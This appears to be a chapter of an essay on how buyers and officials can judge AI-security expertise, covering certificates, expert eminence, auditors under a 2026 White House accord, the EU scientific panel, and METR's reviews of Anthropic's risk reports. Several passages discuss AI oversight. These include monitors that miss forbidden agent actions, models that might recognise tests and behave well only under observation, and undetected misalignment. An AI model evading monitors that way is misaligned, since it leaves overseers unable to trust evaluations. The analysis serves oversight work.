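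### A test for AI-enabled cyberattacks

A question about cyberattacks in the institute's study shows how a joint test can have little effect on either side's estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the study's published data and code, the question concerned whether at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030 would rely on AI and a breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. The median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 21% whether or not this happened, and the median sceptic's estimate barely changed. The question combined two unrelated conditions, and nobody had defined "rely on", the same problem that undermined the claim about 80% of ransomware attacks.

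Suppose instead that Ann and Ben disagree about how much AI helps unskilled criminals break into small companies. They could recruit 200 volunteers who are comfortable with computers but have never hacked anything. They could then ask a university to build a realistic company network, cut off from the internet, and give each volunteer a copy. A random half get an AI agent, and the rest get ordinary tools and saved reference pages. Everyone has five days to steal a marked file. Ann and Ben both expect 10% to succeed without AI, but Ann expects 15% to succeed with it and Ben expects 40%.

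They can then work out what each result would mean. If *k* of the 100 volunteers with AI succeed, the likelihood ratio in favour of Ben is

(0.40 ÷ 0.15)^*k* × (0.60 ÷ 0.85)^(100 − *k*)

| Successes with AI | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 3,800 to 1 for Ann |
| 26 | 1.3 to 1 for Ann |
| 27 | 2.9 to 1 for Ben |
| 30 | about 155 to 1 for Ben |

Ratios as large as 3,800 hold only if the experiment worked properly and either Ann or Ben is exactly right. A result of 26 or 27 would suggest that both are wrong, as the consciousness researchers were about some of their predictions. Ann and Ben should also agree beforehand that if 40 people succeed without AI, the network was too easy, and they will build a harder one and start again.

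Before the test, each should also write down what they would tell the bank after losing. Ben might promise that if fewer than 20 succeed, he will stop recommending that the bank pay for extra protection against amateurs. Each may then propose one follow-up test. Ann might want a person watching the network, since real companies sometimes notice intruders, and Ben might want a newer agent. They would need to finish within a couple of months, or the agent they tested would be out of date.

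The test wouldn't show how many criminals will use AI, or what a skilled gang could do with it. If Ann loses and then objects that volunteers aren't real criminals, the bank can check whether she said so before she saw the results.

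## Do credentials, auditors and official panels show who is competent?

An experiment with 200 volunteers takes months, while reading Ann's CV takes the bank two minutes, so most buyers start with credentials, such as a degree, a certificate, a seat on an official panel or a contract to audit a famous company. A credential shows that somebody else once judged the holder good enough for something. How useful that judgment is depends on what they examined and how long ago.

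Suppose Ann passed a multiple-choice exam on AI security in 2024. Her certificate shows that she knew enough of the syllabus on the day. The examiners never watched her attack an agent, and the syllabus is older than any agent the bank is likely to buy. Other specialists know what the exam covers and will allow for its limits. The bank's managers don't know this and may take the certificate as a general guarantee. It is more likely to mislead them, and they also rely on it more than specialists do.

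A certificate can also become weaker evidence of competence as more people get it. Suppose one in four consultants is competent, and 30% of the competent ones hold a certain certificate, compared with 10% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the bank's confidence in a holder should rise from 25% to 50%. Then large customers start to demand the certificate, consultants cram for it, and soon 90% of the competent ones and 80% of the rest have it. Holding it now raises the bank's confidence only to 27%. Lacking it is stronger evidence and lowers the bank's confidence to 14%, although the bank may then turn away a gifted hacker who has never bothered with exams.

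### Are eminent experts more accurate?

A buyer might look for eminence instead. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) tested whether eminent people predict more accurately. Nearly 10,000 online workers did a dull task, pressing two keys in turn for points, under 18 sets of instructions. Some sets offered money, and others used different encouragement, such as a comparison with other people. The researchers showed 208 academic experts the results for three of the sets and asked them to predict the average score for each of the other 15. They asked PhD students, undergraduates, business students and online workers to do the same.

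The experts predicted scores better than the non-experts, with an average error of 8% of the score. Undergraduates did somewhat worse, business students clearly worse, and online workers much worse. The PhD students, who were partly trained as experts, did at least as well as the academics. Averaging all the experts' forecasts reduced the error to 5%, which was better than 96% of the individual experts. Averaging just five forecasts also reduced the error by a large amount.

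But the experts had no advantage at ranking the 15 sets by effectiveness. Individuals in every group did about equally well, and when DellaVigna and Pope combined each group's forecasts, the online workers' ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one, against 0.83 for the experts. The non-experts had mostly misjudged how hard people would work overall, which makes the predicted scores wrong but not necessarily their order.

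None of the usual marks of distinction identified the more accurate experts. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and people with more citations were less accurate than people with fewer. It made no difference whether an expert had written a paper on the kind of encouragement in question, worked in a particular field or knew the online platform. The experts themselves told DellaVigna and Pope that they expected highly cited people to do best, so a novice who had asked them how to choose an expert would have got bad advice.

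Accuracy on a single easy question, about people who were simply paid for results, did help. Non-experts who were 100 points closer on that question were about 30 points closer on the others, but for experts the gain was only 9 points. Using this accuracy along with signs of effort and confidence, DellaVigna and Pope could pick out the best fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, who beat the experts by 15% on questions not used to select them.

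Only some of this is likely to apply to AI security. The online workers may have been able to rank the instructions because everybody has some experience of what makes people work harder, but hardly anyone has experience of what makes an AI agent leak data. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, members of the public were far less accurate than the specialists or the superforecasters. The bank shouldn't conclude that its cashiers can rank security measures as well as Ben can.

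The result about eminence may carry over better. DellaVigna and Pope found their experts among people who took part in conferences on behavioural economics. All of them knew the subject fairly well, and citations could only separate the more famous from the less famous. A bank with a shortlist of working specialists is in much the same position. I would be more cautious about the finding that familiarity with the setting didn't help, if only because

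the key-pressing task was simple enough to explain on one page. An AI agent connected to a bank's decades-old payment software isn't, and a consultant who has worked with such software before probably does have an advantage.

### Why the National Research Council hesitated

Computer security has argued about formal qualifications before. In 2013 a committee of the US National Research Council considered whether cybersecurity should become a profession with its own entry requirements, as medicine and law are. Its report was *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* The committee found the work too broad and varied to treat as a single occupation. For any particular occupation within it, the committee advised going ahead only if three things were true:

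- the occupation has well-defined and stable characteristics
- its workers have observed deficiencies that professionalisation could help to remedy
- the benefits outweigh the costs

The committee thought requirements would help employers know more about the people they hired and give the public some minimum of quality. But requirements also keep people out, including some good ones, which is a serious drawback in a field that is short of workers. An employer may feel falsely certain that the candidate with the best qualifications is the best one for the job. Knowledge may go out of date before the standard-setters agree on it (the committee called this obsolescence), and workers may stop learning once they meet the standard (ossification).

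On these criteria, only parts of AI security are ready for qualifications. Deciding which accounts the bank's agent may open draws on ideas about access that are decades old, and an exam on it would still be useful in five years. Attacking the model is different, because the tricks that work change with each release. The requirement for observed deficiencies is also harder to meet than it looks, because a deficiency may not last. The false reports sent to curl in 2025 could have prompted calls to license people who report vulnerabilities, but they had stopped being a problem by April 2026, when a licensing board would barely have started work.

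But AI security may never be stable, and officials who wait for it to settle before they set any requirements may wait through several disasters. The committee's advice is therefore most persuasive against requirements that take years to write and years to change.

### The certificates on offer

Organisations that certify people in general computer security now also certify them in AI security. In 2025 ISACA, a professional association that began with auditors of computer systems, launched a certificate called Advanced in AI Security Management for people who already hold one of two well-known general certificates. CompTIA, best known for certifying computer technicians, has added SecAI+. Both use exams, so they can show that a candidate has learned the terms and the standard precautions. This is useful to a bank that would otherwise struggle to tell such a candidate from someone who has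 only just started reading about prompt injection.

Another kind of certificate covers the product. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) mentions a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and a company called AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security controls, with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that includes technical tests, which testers repeat every quarter. This partly solves the problem of old evidence, since the bank would never rely on a result more than about three months old.

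Nobody seems to have published evidence that people with the new certificates find more flaws than people without them, or that certified agents suffer fewer break-ins. The certificates may still have some value, but Lipner concluded that the Orange Book did more harm than good even though the government backed its grades.

It wouldn't be very hard to test whether certificate holders are better at finding flaws. An organiser could give 50 holders and 50 other consultants the same agent with a planted flaw. If 70% of the holders found it and 50% of the others did, the gap would be about two standard errors, just enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. The certificate would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.4, and the bank could decide whether that justified paying holders more. The organisations that sell the exams are the obvious ones to run such a study, but they already collect the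 fees, and the result might be unfavourable to them.

### What the White House accord asks for

The biggest new demand for outside assessors comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX on September 29, 2026. It is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have:

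1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and models that hack or get into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
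4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

An auditor and an evaluator may do quite different work. Say the bank has a program that watches its agent and raises an alarm when the agent does something odd. An auditor might confirm that the program ran every night and that a named employee answered each alarm. An evaluator might make a copy of the agent do ten forbidden things and count the alarms. If the program misses all ten, the bank may be unprotected even though its records are perfect. A company could satisfy the third layer by hiring either one.

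Desai notes that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to make the assessment, what independence requires, or what to do about conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different amounts of effort.

The companies agreed the first deadlines with the government's AI task force on December 3. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

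The companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards have to exist. If each company writes its own standards, an auditor could truthfully report that the company meets them, but a reader would still need to know whether the standards were any good.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries the Reuters report, doesn't name an auditor chosen by any of the six companies. Anthropic had suggested a candidate for a similar role in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "such as METR" ongoing access like an employee's. An organisation like METR could presumably count as an evaluator under the accord, but the companies are free to choose an accounting firm instead. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety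 pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), so someone may soon have to choose experts for that too.

### Should auditors need qualifications?

Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and an independent check on the quality of the work. In two of her examples, customers can be misled without anyone lying. In one, a firm helps to design a company's controls and later gives them a favourable review. In the other, the firm agrees to examine only part of the system, and customers assume its approval covers everything.

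Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, adds that rules would protect careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them. That seems right. Suppose a careful assessment costs $2 million and often finds something embarrassing, while a quick one costs $200,000 and never does. If both satisfy the accord, a company that only wants to keep its promise will buy the quick one, and after a few years the careful auditors may have given up.

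Desai's article openly acknowledges that her company, Schellman, sells audits. It provides accredited assessments of AI systems, so a rule that assessors need accreditation would bring it customers and keep out some of its rivals. Her disclosure proposal benefits Schellman less, because any firm, accredited or not, can disclose who pays it and what it left out. A novice can also use that information straight away. Her proposal for minimum qualifications deserves more suspicion, because it matches her company's interest most closely and because nobody yet knows which qualifications go with good assessments.

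Setting the requirements now would probably mean borrowing them from accounting or general computer security, which would exclude some of the people who know most about AI models. Desai herself says that neither technical skill nor auditing experience is enough to assess every part of an AI system, and she worries that an expensive process would shut out smaller developers.

Strict rules on independence could have a similar effect. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would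 normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

The ties are a reason for caution, and METR was right to disclose them. But in a small field, the people who understand the systems best often know the people who build them. Suppose 100 people apply to assess a company, and 25 of them are competent. Fifteen of the competent applicants and 15 of the others have close ties to AI companies. Excluding everybody with ties leaves 70 applicants, of whom ten are competent, so the chance that an applicant picked at random is competent falls from 25% to 14%. The rule may still be worthwhile, because the competent applicants who remain are less likely to be lenient toward a friend.

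For now, the case for making assessors disclose their ties, their methods and the scope of their work is much stronger than the case for deciding which of them are qualified. Disclosure would also produce some of the evidence needed to set sensible qualifications.

### How the EU chooses its experts

The European Union's AI Act sets criteria for the experts on a scientific panel that advises officials on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. The panel can formally alert officials if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, selects up to 60 members. Each must have up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

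| | Assessors under the White House accord | The EU's scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The company they will assess | The European Commission |
| Expertise | No definition | Up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI |
| Independence | Required, with no definition | No dependence on any AI provider, and a public declaration of interests |
| Term | None set | 24 months, renewable |
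| Main task | To assess one company's controls | To advise on models and warn of risks |

The biggest difference is who chooses. A company has some reason to prefer a lenient assessor. The Commission has no product to sell, but it may have other preferences. Officials who have just passed a law would probably prefer not to be told it was pointless. The Act also requires the Commission to ensure a fair balance of gender and geography, which may be a good idea for other reasons but doesn't test accuracy.

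The criteria do not require a track record. The Commission has to judge expertise from the outside, and the easiest evidence to find for a scientist is a list of publications. DellaVigna and Pope's results suggest that such a list is a poor way to choose among specialists. The Commission could add a simple test by asking every applicant for a few dated forecasts about AI models and checking the scores when members' terms come up for renewal.

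Although 24 months is a short term for an official body, it is a long time in AI security. Someone the Commission appointed for up-to-date expertise will spend most of the second year judging models that didn't exist when they joined. But with 60 members, the panel can still work well if some of them know last year's models best, as long as it doesn't ask all 60 to vote on every question.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

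METR's reviews of Anthropic are an example of outside assessment in practice. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which roughly means pursuing aims that their makers don't want. The argument's eight claims include that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally but that nobody has noticed.

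Anthropic gives four reasons for that last claim. They are its experience with earlier models, its experiments with adversarial training, the way it trained the models in question, and the results of its tests for misalignment. Suppose you start with a 10% chance that a model has severe misalignment of this kind, and each reason has a likelihood ratio of 4 against it. If the four were independent, they would have a combined ratio of 256 and would lower the chance to about 0.04%. But suppose there is a 5% chance that such a model could get past all four, for instance by recognising tests and behaving well in them. The combined ratio then can't exceed 20, however many reasons of this sort Anthropic adds, and the chance can't fall below about 0.55%. (The figures are invented. Anthropic does list the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes among the report's limitations.)

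Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to remove any part of the review or stop its publication, but did neither. METR says it changed some wording and improved its method in response to Anthropic's comments, but didn't change any conclusions.

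Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July was low. But they believed this mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic had trained them well or could contain them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

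METR's last criticism is about likelihood ratios, although METR doesn't put it that way. If Anthropic's methods would have led it to write "the risk is low" whether or not that was true, the statement is almost no evidence. An official who reads only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this, and would also miss that the agreement is temporary. It relies on the model's limited abilities, which the next model is supposed to overcome, whereas good safeguards might still work on that model.

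METR had reached a similar verdict in May on a different danger, that AI might take over research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a survey of people who used the model. METR thought the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

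The May review was more useful than an endorsement of Anthropic's survey would have been, because it gave readers two partly separate grounds for the conclusion, Anthropic's and METR's. METR's pattern of criticising the reasoning and accepting the conclusion might still look suspicious, since an assessor who wanted to seem tough without upsetting anyone would do the same. The October review adds less, because METR made no new observations for it. But like a colleague who reads Ben's report critically without testing the agent, METR could still look for bad arguments, and it found several problems.

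### What a reader can infer from hidden evidence

METR published two more assessments in November, this time with far better access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, figures from training and time with its researchers between August 12 and October 29. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

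METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It says that Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up. METR had the right to state its main conclusions and to say whether Anthropic had removed anything from the report and whether the findings depended on the removed material.

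That right is valuable because it lets a reader learn whether the hidden evidence makes the company look better or worse without seeing it. In October, some examples that Anthropic had kept out of its public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who trusts METR should therefore think less of the monitoring too.

Brinsa gives another case. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said a figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public statement was consistent with all of this, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),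 also from November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

None of this lets a reader check METR. Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR needs Anthropic's cooperation for future assessments and could lose it by complaining, so its criticisms probably deserve more trust than its agreement.

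A company's right to stop publication of a review, which Anthropic had in October, raises a separate problem. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's models are dangerous. A reviewer would call the risk low 90% of the time if it is low, and 30% of the time if it is high. A published review that calls the risk low is three times as likely if the risk is low as if it is high, so the official's estimate of the danger should fall from 10% to 3.6%. The company's veto doesn't change this if the official knows there was only one reviewer, because the company wouldn't have blocked good news.

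But if the company quietly hires three reviewers who reach their verdicts independently, and publishes only the most favourable verdict, the ratio falls to about 1.5 and the estimate falls only to 6.8%. The ratio also falls to 1.5 if a single reviewer, hoping for another contract, would rate a high risk as low 60% of the time instead of 30%.

Silence can be informative too. Suppose the official knows that one honest reviewer has finished and that the company would block any bad review. If nothing appears, the official's estimate of danger should rise from 10% to 44%, because silence is seven times as likely if there is danger (0.7) as if there is not (0.1). This works only if the official knows that a review took place. The December deadlines help a little, because each of the six companies has agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month. They would help much more if the companies also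 had to name the auditor and announce when the report was due. As things stand, a company could say for years that the review was still under way, and nobody outside could tell whether that was true.
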